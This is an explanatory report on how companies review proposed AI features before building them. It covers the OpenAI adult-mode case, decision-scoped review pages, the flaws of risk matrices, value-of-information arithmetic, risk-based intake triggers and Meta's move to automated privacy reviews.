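To find out how often reviews go round in circles, researchers would need records of whether the team had any evidence or option at each meeting that it didn't have at the previous one. A company could compile these from its calendar and minutes in an afternoon. The total time from proposal to decision isn't enough, because twelve weeks could be ten weeks of waiting for a lawyer and two of useful testing. Some companies evidently think their reviews take too long, and Meta has changed its own to speed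 them up, but the delays may be only time spent waiting.

Neglect is therefore well documented, while paralysis is plausible but supported by much weaker evidence. A company that cuts review because it assumes it has too much may be fixing the wrong problem. But a team that really is stuck still has a problem, even though most other teams aren't stuck.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults is one of the best-known recent cases of a company that couldn't decide whether to release a feature. In May 2024, before it announced the plan, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts" (Michigan Public, 2024). In August 2025, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a "sex bot avatar" would increase growth and that the company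 had resisted the temptation to add one.

Two months later, Altman announced that verified adults would get erotica in December. The company's stated principle was to "treat adult users like adults". Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), when critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

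The plan depended on keeping children out. OpenAI told Fortune (2025), for another article, that it was building software to predict whether a user was under 18. If the prediction was uncertain, ChatGPT would treat the user as a child, and an adult could then prove their age. This default doesn't protect a teenager whom the software confidently classifies as an adult.

OpenAI did not launch in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council of outside experts it had chosen to advise it on wellbeing and AI. All of them opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that erotica from a chatbot could make people emotionally dependent on it, and that minors would find ways to access it. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach",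 citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

OpenAI continued to work on the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that at one point the age software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10%, but for the share of all users whom the software might misclassify. The 12% figure is more useful because it covers only the error the check is meant to prevent, whereas the 10% also includes adults mistaken for children, which is merely a nuisance.

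In early March, OpenAI postponed the feature again, without setting a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality. It said it still believed in the principle, but "getting the experience right will take more time". The statement didn't mention the advisers, children or emotional dependence.

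Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), OpenAI cited a lack of hard data on these effects.

The Next Web's account of the Financial Times report gives several other reasons. Engineers had spent years training models to avoid sexual material and found it hard to reverse this safely. When they trained on data that included such material, the models also described bestiality and incest, and the engineers had trouble filtering this out. Some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for something with "relatively small upside".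 OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for users' deaths.

Outsiders disagreed about which reason mattered most. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed to growing public pressure over children's safety and mental health in comments to Axios. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "a pure business decision", like OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora the same week. The two explanations overlap, because public anger and lawsuits also hurt a product's business prospects.

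The project was still on hold in September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied. Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) reported that testers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media found in October that some of the promised protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work properly. That feature is separate from adult mode, but the result matters for adult mode too, because even if OpenAI could identify every teenager correctly, it would still need a safe version of ChatGPT to give them.

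#### A loop or a late review

Between October 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI mostly made progress on the question of whether to build, rather than going round in circles. It learned how often its age-checking software failed and what its models wrote after training on sexual material. It also seems to have considered a narrower option, since the planned version would have produced explicit text but no explicit pictures, audio or video. It then reached a decision, at least for the time being.

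The review worked, but late, and outside pressure may have been much of the reason. OpenAI announced the feature and its date before it had solved the main problems, and although its advisers were unanimous in January, work continued for about two more months. Nobody needed a prototype to predict that teenagers would try to get in or that some users would become attached. The company needed working software to learn that the age check missed one minor in eight, but it could have decided beforehand what miss rate would be too high. If it had made those predictions and set that limit before October, it could have avoided a public promise and perhaps months of engineering.

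Reviewers inside the company may also have had reason to be careful. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dismissed its head of product policy soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". The public reports can't show who is right.

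Since March, the debate looks more like it is going round in circles, or could start to. The "long-term research" has a subject but no announced deadline, and OpenAI's reported statement doesn't say what result would lead it to release the feature or drop it for good. The delay is useful if the research is under way. Otherwise, the company has either quietly cancelled the project or will have the same argument again the next time usage falls.

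Research can answer only part of the question, because people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about the launch. It could show how many minors get past the age check and whether explicit chats make people more dependent on ChatGPT. Suppose it found that these chats harm one adult user in 200. Altman's comparison with films suggests that adults should be free to take that risk, while an adviser who has read about the suicides might think no company should offer them such chats.

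## Tying a review to a decision

A decision-scoped review covers one named choice, with fixed options, an owner, a deadline and conditions for reopening it. The team fills in a single page before anyone argues for or against the feature. The page for the neighbourhood assistant, which the team has been debating since March, might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Which version of the assistant, if any, the engineers start building in July |
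| Options | The full version; a narrow version covering only streets, events and services; a better search box and a pinned page of answers; nothing |
| Limits | Posts about children and posts containing a private address never reach the model |
| Harms that could change the choice | Someone finds a person who is hiding; neighbours act on a false summary |
| Evidence sought | 200 attempts to locate invented residents on a test board; a conversation with a domestic abuse charity |
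| Owner | The director who runs the whole message board |
| Deadline | 30 June |
| Default | The engineers build the narrow version |
| Reopen if | Someone gets hurt, the law changes, or an engineer demonstrates a new way to protect people named in posts |

The choice should be an action that somebody will or won't take. The director can decide by the end of June which version the engineers should start on, but a discussion of whether the assistant is ethical could go on for years. Because this choice doesn't settle whether to offer the assistant in every town, objections that matter only to that later decision can wait for the launch review.

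The team should apply its limits before it weighs benefits, and rule out any option that breaks one, however popular that option would be. Each limit should describe the design, because nobody can prove that a bad outcome will never happen. An engineer can check whether posts about children reach the model, but not whether the assistant will ever endanger a child. There should also be few limits, because if every worry becomes one, every option will break at least one and the team will start making exceptions.

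The decision owner needs the power to choose any option, including building nothing. The product manager is a poor candidate because their career depends so much on launches. The privacy lawyer is also a poor candidate because nobody will blame a lawyer when a newcomer misses a flood warning. The director is a better choice because they answer for both. The lawyer can still rule out an option that the law forbids, but otherwise gives advice, preferably in writing. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a one-page outline for a conference session, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) point out that an engineer who finds a project unacceptable typically has no say because someone higher up decides. Naming the decision owner shows the engineer whom to persuade, even though the engineer still has no say.

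The deadline has to be late enough for the evidence to arrive and early enough that the director still has a choice. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, a small version of Collingridge's dilemma, with AI agents that write software. The paper is a proposal drawn from 20 sources on slowing down software development, and it doesn't test any schedule. But it suggests a useful addition to the page, a statement of what the engineers and their agents may build while the review is open. If they finish the full version in May, the director will be deciding in June whether to throw it away.

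If there is no decision by 30 June, the default takes effect, so whoever likes the default best can gain by stalling. The product manager could miss meetings if the default were to build the full version, and the lawyer could do the same if it were to cancel the project. The narrow version is probably neither side's first choice, so making it the default gives both a reason to bring evidence to the meetings. But if every new option could do grave and permanent damage, the default should be to build nothing.

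Setting conditions for reopening a decision lets people debate it again when something relevant has changed, but not merely because somebody dislikes the result. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, recommend setting such conditions for any AI project that an organisation abandons. One of the 28 practitioners they surveyed had abandoned a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, partly over ethical concerns, and thought the organisation might return to it with "better employee bandwidth". More staff wouldn't necessarily resolve those concerns. Another had given up a system for finding high-risk labour operations because reliable records of offenders were hard to get, and would reconsider it in partnership with front-line organisations. That condition is better because those organisations might have the records.

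No trial seems to have compared product teams that used a review like this with teams that didn't. Most of this page is based on ordinary experience of deadlines and on general decision theory, which works out what follows from a given set of options, probabilities and values. Most of the practitioners in the survey had no set process for deciding whether to build, but that doesn't prove that having one improves decisions. Researchers have studied the scoring of harms, a common part of such reviews, much more closely and found serious faults in it.

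### Which harms can change the choice

A harm session might identify 40 harms, but the director needs perhaps three or four of them. A harm that is about equally likely under every option can't affect the choice between them. The assistant will sometimes get bin day wrong whether or not it answers questions about people, so that error belongs on the engineers' repair list.

To rank the others, the team can ask how badly each would hurt one person, how likely it is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could put it right. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, non-binding guidance on AI and human rights approved in February 2025, uses almost the same four factors. According to Shift's *Pillar 2*, the United Nations' principles for business base severity on three of them: a harm's scale, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it. When a company can't deal with every harm at once,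 Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24* gives priority to those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. It doesn't mention likelihood, so a fatal harm doesn't rank lower just because it is rare.

| Harm | Severity for one person | Likelihood in the first year | People affected | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man finds the street where his former wife is hiding | Possibly fatal | Under 1% | One household | No |
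| Neighbours confront a carer whom a summary has turned into a suspect | Frightening, perhaps violent | Fairly likely | A few | Partly |
| A summary says that the corner shop failed a hygiene inspection | Lost income | Likely | A handful of traders | Mostly, with a quick correction |
| Residents stop answering one another | Mild | Unknown | Thousands | Slowly, if at all |

These are guesses, and "unknown" is an acceptable one. Many companies would now turn the words into numbers and multiply them, using a grid called a risk matrix. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual version, which scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means less than 1% and a 5 means more than 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience, and a 5 is a death or at least $10 million in damage. On that scale, the murder of the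 former wife would score 5 (1 × 5), the same as a wrong bin day (5 × 1), which is almost certain to happen at some point.

Multiplying the scores doesn't make sense because they only show an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the leak that loses five times as much fuel gets the lower rating.

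Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may clearly and correctly rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which is roughly the pattern of the neighbourhood assistant's harms.

The problem may be smaller in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tried a matrix on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones. The matrix's categories agreed with the calculated risks for the real infections, and it put hazards in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented data. They concluded that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

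But their calculated risks were odd too. The researchers multiplied each measured frequency by a severity number they had assigned. By that formula, Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, was 900 times as great a risk as HIV. Good data on frequency doesn't help much if the severity numbers are guesses, and at the idea stage the neighbourhood team would be guessing both.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) still strongly recommends risk matrices to AI companies, partly because they are easy to use. It also warns that describing a risk in more detail splits it into several risks with lower ratings. If the team divides "someone uses the assistant to find a person" into burglars, stalkers, debt collectors and former partners, each looks less serious than the original entry.

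Adding factors can make a score harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". The reviewers couldn't tell how the company had arrived at the component scores. Discussing a similar method, Krisper asks whether a hazard is less severe just because somebody can detect it.

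The neighbourhood team can avoid most of this by keeping the columns as words or ranges. The director can start with the severe and permanent harms, and ask whether each is likely enough to rule out an option.

### Between yes and no

In its first meetings the team discussed only the full version, so every doubt about it counted as a reason to build nothing.

A narrower feature leaves out the part most likely to do harm, which for the assistant means posts about private individuals. This works only if the harm comes from the part removed. According to Chappidi and Singh, HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept offering the algorithm. That change wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to software screening people at all.

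Another option is to test before choosing, which doesn't always require software. After Missouri announced that it planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses filled in assessments to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes this case among 40 campaigns against algorithms. The neighbourhood company could do something similar in an afternoon by giving a moderator 20 posts that mention the same resident and asking what a stranger could work out from them.

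A prototype allows a larger test, such as the 200 attempts to locate invented residents. Even if every attempt failed, the team couldn't be sure the assistant was safe, because if it gave away a location in 1.5% of attempts, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200. With 1,000 real attempts a year, that rate would mean 15 people found.

In a staged release, the company starts with a few towns and adds more only if the results are good enough. It needs stop conditions, which are results that oblige it to pause or withdraw the feature. Like any threshold, they should be on paper before the first usage figures arrive. For the narrow assistant, the conditions might be:

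- If the assistant helps anyone locate a private person, staff switch it off the same day.
- If more than two false statements about businesses stay uncorrected for a day in any month, the company adds no new towns.
- If strangers' posts get a fifth fewer replies after six months than in towns without the assistant, the director reviews the whole feature.

The person on duty has to be able to switch the assistant off without asking the product manager. Staff also have to look for these events, since the people harmed may not have accounts. A complaints form open to everybody and a monthly call to the domestic abuse charity would catch some of these events. The condition about locating people takes effect only after someone has been put in danger, so it can limit the number of victims but can't replace a design that prevents the harm.

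Postponing a decision makes sense when one fact would settle it and somebody can find that fact out. The page should name the fact, the person responsible, the date and what the company would do in response to each answer. For example, the lawyer could have until 31 August to get the model provider's written promise to delete posts within 30 days. Without that promise, the company would use another provider. As the press reported it, OpenAI's plan to do long-term research before deciding on ChatGPT's adult mode had no such date or test.

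Refusal means the company won't build the feature. Barocas and colleagues ask whether people who refuse a technology want to reject it completely or halt it until there are rules, and the company should say which it means. Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, encourage researchers to describe the alternatives they abandoned and explain why. For the neighbourhood assistant, a paragraph describing the feature and the reasons for abandoning it would be enough, and it could save the next product manager from proposing the same feature in two years.

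Early refusals leave little evidence. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, and organisations had dropped 85% of them only after release. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91. But such a database mostly records systems that upset people after release. The surveyed practitioners described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or that they thought should have been abandoned, many of them before release. Ethical concerns played a part in only three, while problems with data, models or evaluation played a part in 14.

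Chappidi and Singh suggest citing costs to argue against projects that are also unethical. This may work, but the objection no longer holds if the feature gets cheaper to build.

### One-way and two-way doors

In Amazon's 2015 shareholder letter, founder Jeff Bezos divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions are "one-way doors". A company can't reverse them, so it should make them slowly and consult widely. Type 2 decisions are reversible, or two-way doors, and one person or a small group with good judgement should make them quickly. Bezos thought most decisions were Type 2, and that large companies tend to treat them as Type 1 and become slow and less inventive as a result.

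This is good advice for much of the neighbourhood team's work. If the assistant's greeting annoys people, an engineer can change it within hours, without a committee's approval.

But Bezos was considering what a company can reverse for itself. The neighbourhood company can switch the assistant off within an hour, so the launch is a two-way door for the company. Switching it off won't hide the former wife again if her former husband has already learned the name of the street. She would have to move, so the launch, which she didn't choose, is a one-way door for her.

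Withdrawing an algorithm has often not undone the harm it caused. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied. When people had already used an abandoned algorithm, its owners mostly let its past decisions stand. For example, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody looked again at the CVs that one hiring algorithm had rejected.

Most owners paid no compensation either. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefit fraud because of an algorithm. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. None of the owners paid for harms such as distress. The researchers chose cases that were varied and well documented, so the proportions may not hold for algorithms in general.

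After protests, British exam boards withdrew the school-leaving grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do this because they knew which students were affected and had another set of grades. The neighbourhood company would have neither advantage. It could keep a record of which answers mentioned whom so that it could at least warn people, but that record would also be useful to a stalker.

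A launch can also become harder for the company to reverse. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could abandon a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm on which other work depended. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before people complained that its chatbot, Tessa, gave harmful advice. Withdrawing the chatbot didn't bring back the staff. This is another reason for the neighbourhood company to keep its search box and its moderators for as long as it wants to be able to reverse the launch.

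In a footnote to Amazon's letter, Bezos says little about the opposite mistake, making one-way decisions lightly, because companies that do this habitually "go extinct before they get large". That is plausible when a company suffers from its own mistakes. But if the harm falls on outsiders, a company can repeat the mistake for years and still grow.

### What more evidence is worth

Suppose the director wonders whether to spend another two months studying the risk. In decision theory, information is valuable only if it could lead to a better choice, and its value can be calculated.

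The team guesses there is a 15% chance of serious harm. It gives each outcome a score that combines the benefits and harms to everybody. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | No serious harm (85%) | Serious harm (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | +100 | −400 | 25 |
| Narrow version | +60 | −40 | 45 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25 for the full version and 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 40 = 45 for the narrow version. On these figures, the director should choose the narrow version.

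Suppose an infallible expert could tell the director whether serious harm was coming. If it wasn't, the director would build the full version and gain 100. If it was, the director would build nothing, since even the narrow version would lose 40. Before hearing the answer, the director can expect a gain of 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 = 85.

If the only choice is the full version or nothing, the best average without the expert is 25, so perfect knowledge is worth 85 − 25 = 60. If the narrow version is also an option, the best average rises to 45, and perfect knowledge is worth only 85 − 45 = 40. These figures are upper limits on the value of a study. A study isn't worth doing if its drawbacks, including two months in which newcomers have no assistant, outweigh the limit that applies.

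Real studies are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. Suppose a trial would give a warning in 80% of cases where harm was coming and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. If there is no warning, the chance of harm falls to about 4% and the director builds the full version. If there is a warning, the chance rises to about 59% and the narrow version is barely better than building nothing. The trial raises the average from 45 to about 65, so it is worth about 20 points.

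A less accurate trial might catch only half the real dangers and give false warnings in a fifth of the safe cases. It would be worth 13 points if the team had to choose between the full version and nothing, but only 0.2 points if it could also choose the narrow version. A team that has found a good middle option often doesn't need to learn much more before choosing it.

The same figures show how much disagreement the team can tolerate. The full version is best if the chance of harm is below 10%, the narrow version is best between 10% and 60%, and building nothing is best above that. If the product manager believes the chance is 12% and the lawyer believes it is 40%, both should choose the narrow version, and they don't need to settle who is right.

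The mathematics is valid for any numbers, but the result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, so the team should at least try a few different values. If serious harm under the narrow version were scored as a loss of 400 points instead of 40, that version would average −9, and the full version would have the higher average.

### What the sum leaves out

The figure of −400 doesn't show who loses. Suppose the company and its users gain 100 from the full version whether or not serious harm occurs, and outsiders lose 500 if it does. With the narrow version, the company and its users gain 60, and outsiders lose 100 if serious harm occurs. The totals are the same as before.

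A company that counted only itself and its users would compare 100 with 60 and build the full version. No study of the harm could change that choice, so the value of perfect knowledge would be zero instead of 40, and the company would have no reason to pay for a study.

The sum also lets many small benefits outweigh a grave harm to one person. Suppose twice as many people use the assistant to save a few minutes. The benefits double, but the danger to outsiders, including the woman who is hiding, stays the same. The full version now averages 200 − 75 = 125 and the narrow version averages 120 − 15 = 105, so the full version scores higher.

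The product manager and the lawyer disagreed about this. A company that agrees with the lawyer that no number of users can cancel her right not to be put in danger should include that right among its limits and remove any option that violates it before doing the sum.

The limits on the neighbourhood team's page aren't strong enough, because the full version could keep every address away from the model and still work out someone's street from several passing mentions. If the director adds a rule that no version may combine posts about private individuals, the full version is ruled out, and the team must choose between building the narrow version and building nothing. Perfect knowledge would then raise the average result from 45 points to 0.85 × 60 = 51. Since that is a gain of only 6 points, the team can stop studying the question.

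Such a rule deprives newcomers of some useful answers. A person who dislikes a feature can also use the rule as a tactic by calling any objection a matter of rights. The director should ask whose right the design would violate and which part would violate it.

### Whether a narrow question hides a bigger one

A page of options may make the product seem inevitable. People who spend June comparing versions of the assistant may never ask whether a neighbourhood needs one. Chappidi and Singh cite earlier research which found that most toolkits for responsible AI take the decision to develop a system for granted. Johnson and colleagues add that repairs can't remove harm that comes from a system's existence. For example, a more accurate surveillance tool may still violate people's rights, and may do so more effectively.

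Baumer and Silberman distinguish deciding whether to build a technology at all from deciding which features to include. They suggest asking whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves a version of the problem that suits computers rather than the real problem.

One of their examples is a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to show where tomatoes would grow best. The gardener could instead ask other local gardeners, who know the soil and weather, and might make friends by doing so. The same could be true on the message board, where a newcomer who asks when the bins go out gets an answer and also meets a neighbour. If newcomers' real problem is that they don't know anyone, the assistant may answer their questions but make that problem worse.

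The full version is also hard to defend when the harms are compared, because it would improve on an evening of scrolling, while the worst harm on the list is a death. The narrow version is easier to defend, but a pinned page of answers might provide most of the same benefit.

The page can include these questions by listing "nothing" and the low-tech option and asking someone to argue for each, though they may not argue well. Whoever writes the list also has much control over the result. A product manager could set the full version against two hopeless alternatives, so the director should let someone outside the product team, such as a moderator, add an option. If people disagree about whether the company should answer questions about residents at all, that can be a separate choice with its own page and an earlier deadline.

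So the objection justifies care about who writes the options, but it is a weak reason to keep the discussion unlimited. The team never seriously considered a pinned page, even though it spent March to May asking in the broadest possible terms whether to build the assistant.

There are some questions that no company's review can settle. Barocas and colleagues ask how people should decide collectively which technologies their societies need and want. The director can decide what this company will offer, but not whether everyone's neighbours should be searchable. But Baumer and Silberman, who had built systems themselves, don't want designers to give up, and one of their recommendations is "Don't Stop Building".

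### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Shortly before the deadline, someone may argue that a competitor will launch the full version anyway, so refusing to build it would lose customers and protect nobody.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will offer an identical assistant, and that a second one would then make no difference to residents. On average, the company's launch adds only a fifth of the harm it would cause if there were no rival. It also adds only a fifth of the benefit, because newcomers would probably have got their answers from the rival. A project worth −50 points to everyone together becomes worth −10, and one worth +25 becomes worth +5. The likely rival makes the launch matter less, but it can't turn a harmful project into a beneficial one. The company might still profit by taking customers from the rival, but that isn't a benefit to the neighbourhood.

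The calculation changes if the rival's product would be more dangerous and the company's product would replace it. For example, a narrow assistant might stop residents from pasting whole threads into a general-purpose chatbot. Anyone who makes this argument should name the rival, explain why they expect it to launch, and explain why people would switch to the company's product instead of using both. The argument looks weak for the full version because no other company has the board's posts.

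The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If several companies each build a feature because they expect the others to, they will all have predicted correctly, even if none of them wanted to go first. And if it would be wrong for the company to help the former husband find the woman who is hiding from him, it is still wrong when a rival is willing to do it.

There is little direct evidence on whether one developer's refusal prevents harm. The closest cases in Johnson and colleagues are refusals by customers. When cities such as Palo Alto dropped PredPol, which sold software for predicting crime, the company still had contracts with dozens of other American cities. It later changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking acquired some of its intellectual property and was still maintaining versions of the software when the study came out in 2024. The refusals ended those cities' contracts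 but didn't remove the product from the market.

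## Matching the depth of review to the risk

The director of the message board can give the neighbourhood assistant several hours in June because few other proposals need that much attention. A company with hundreds of proposals can't bring together a director, a lawyer and a moderator for each one. If it tries, dangerous features wait in the same queue as changes to button colours, and tired reviewers start to skim the proposals.

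Large companies therefore sort proposals by risk first and review only some of them closely. The sorting is an important decision because the people whose job is to look for harm may never see a proposal rated low risk.

### Intake questions

Sorting usually starts with a short form that the product team fills in at the concept stage. The answers should be facts that somebody else can check. "Is this feature risky?" is a poor question because the person answering it wants to launch. Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns requirements based on their answers. The company added quality checks at the same time to make sure the sorting is sound.

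The neighbourhood company could manage with five questions. The table compares the answers for the assistant with those for a change to the app's button colour.

| Question | New button colour | Neighbourhood assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use information about people without an account? | No | Yes |
| Can users learn something about a person that used to take real effort to find? | No | Yes |
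| Could it affect anyone's safety, home, job or income? | No | Yes |
| Does it use information about children? | No | Yes |
| If it hurts someone, would switching it off put that right? | Yes | No |

A proposal with no worrying answers is low risk. The team follows the company's standard rules on things like accessibility and deleting data, and needs no meeting. One worrying answer puts a proposal in the middle level, where a specialist spends an hour or two with the team and may run a harm brainstorming session. A feature that could do severe, irreversible harm gets a full decision-scoped review whatever the other answers are. The answers shouldn't be added up as points, because four reassuring answers could then outweigh a terrible one. "Don't know" should count as a worrying answer, because otherwise teams will have a reason not to find out.

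The second question comes from the Grok case. xAI asked only whether the @Grok account involved new data, and by that test alone the neighbourhood assistant would look harmless.

Teams soon learn which answers lead to a slow review. A product manager might answer "no" to the first question by deciding that the plumber and the corner shop are businesses rather than people. Someone outside the team should therefore compare a sample of the forms with the concept pages.

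### Triggers and escalation

A trigger is a fact that sends a proposal to deeper review automatically. Microsoft calls the cases that need deeper review "sensitive uses", and teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI about them, according to the company's entry in the Hiroshima reporting framework. The three triggers, with Microsoft's examples, concern life chances (a system that decides who gets healthcare first), serious injury (safety alerts in a factory), and human rights (cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling).

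The neighbourhood assistant would qualify under the second trigger, but only because Microsoft counts both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a man using the assistant to find his former wife.

The office has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them arrived in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Nearly 30% were products built for a particular customer, often in healthcare. These are counts of submissions, so they don't show how many products the reviewers changed or stopped.

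One reviewed product was Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. Its team made it require approval before sending or changing anything the user hadn't already authorised. It also won't assess an individual employee's performance, which protects people who may never use it. Microsoft doesn't say whether the reviewers introduced that restriction or the team had already planned it.

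Any list of triggers goes out of date. In 2025 Microsoft started a separate programme for capabilities that its formal policies may not cover yet, such as an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. A smaller company could get some of the same benefit by sending the first feature of any new kind to a specialist, even if it matches none of the triggers.

Anyone in the company should also be able to request a deeper review by writing a sentence about who could get hurt. The moderator, for example, may know that residents post about a women's refuge, which no question on the form would reveal. A named person should reply to each request within a few days. If requests go to the product manager, the people with the most awkward knowledge may not bother to make them.

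Small changes can also add up until a feature needs a higher level of review. Suppose the company launches an assistant that only answers questions about bins. In the autumn an engineer adds local events, in the winter the names of their organisers, and in the spring a search by name. Each change looks small compared with the previous version. The team should compare every change with the last version that had a proper review, and fill in the form again when the data, the model or the audience changes.

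### Small error rates at high volume

Meta's *Privacy progress update* says the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or 21,600 a year. Suppose one in 20 needs a deep review, and the intake form correctly sorts 95% of the dangerous proposals and 95% of the harmless ones. These rates are hypothetical, but 95% accuracy would be good for a short questionnaire.

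| | Sorted as high risk | Sorted as low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really high risk | 1,026 | 54 | 1,080 |
| Really low risk | 1,026 | 19,494 | 20,520 |
| Total | 2,052 | 19,548 | 21,600 |

About one dangerous proposal a week gets through without a deep review, and half of the deep reviews are unnecessary. A company with 40 proposals a year and the same rates would miss about one dangerous proposal a decade, so it would probably never notice the weakness in its form.

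A stricter form misses fewer dangerous proposals but creates more work for the specialists. If it caught 99% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless ones, it would miss only 11 a year. The specialists would then have about 4,150 deep reviews to do instead of 2,050, and unless the company hired more specialists, each review would get about half the time.

Companies can look for the dangerous proposals they missed by auditing those rated low-risk, but a small random audit is unlikely to find any. With 54 dangerous proposals among 19,548, a random check of 100 has a 24% chance of including at least one. Auditors would need to check about 1,050 for a 95% chance.

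Auditors can do better by checking where mistakes are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the low-risk proposals use information about people without accounts, and that group contains 40 of the 54 mistakes. A check of 100 proposals from the group has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. When auditors find one, they should also identify which question failed to catch it, because the other 39 may have been missed for the same reason. A badly written rule produces the same mistake every time, so it does more damage than the scattered mistakes human reviewers tend to make, but it is easier to fix.

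### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, people at Meta did almost all the reviews of new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and product teams needed their approval to launch a feature. On 31 May that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments.

Under the plan, a product team fills out a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a review. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

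Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits decisions no person has reviewed. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. Both could be true, since a change to a teenager's settings page may be trivial. The safety of automating these reviews would then depend on how well the company separates trivial changes from risky ones.

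Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought the company could automate reviews to some extent, but that too much automation would make them worse. He said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them largely on how fast they launch. Some earlier self-assessments, he said, had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive worried about the effects on outsiders, saying that "negative externalities of product changes are less likely to be prevented".

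Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, because people can only do so much, but that people should still check the results.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a June interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had looked at the decisions they kept making, written down the ones they could settle in advance, and had software apply them. His example was a set of rules, written by people, for deleting data. If the software flags a problem or the rules don't cover a case, a person takes over.

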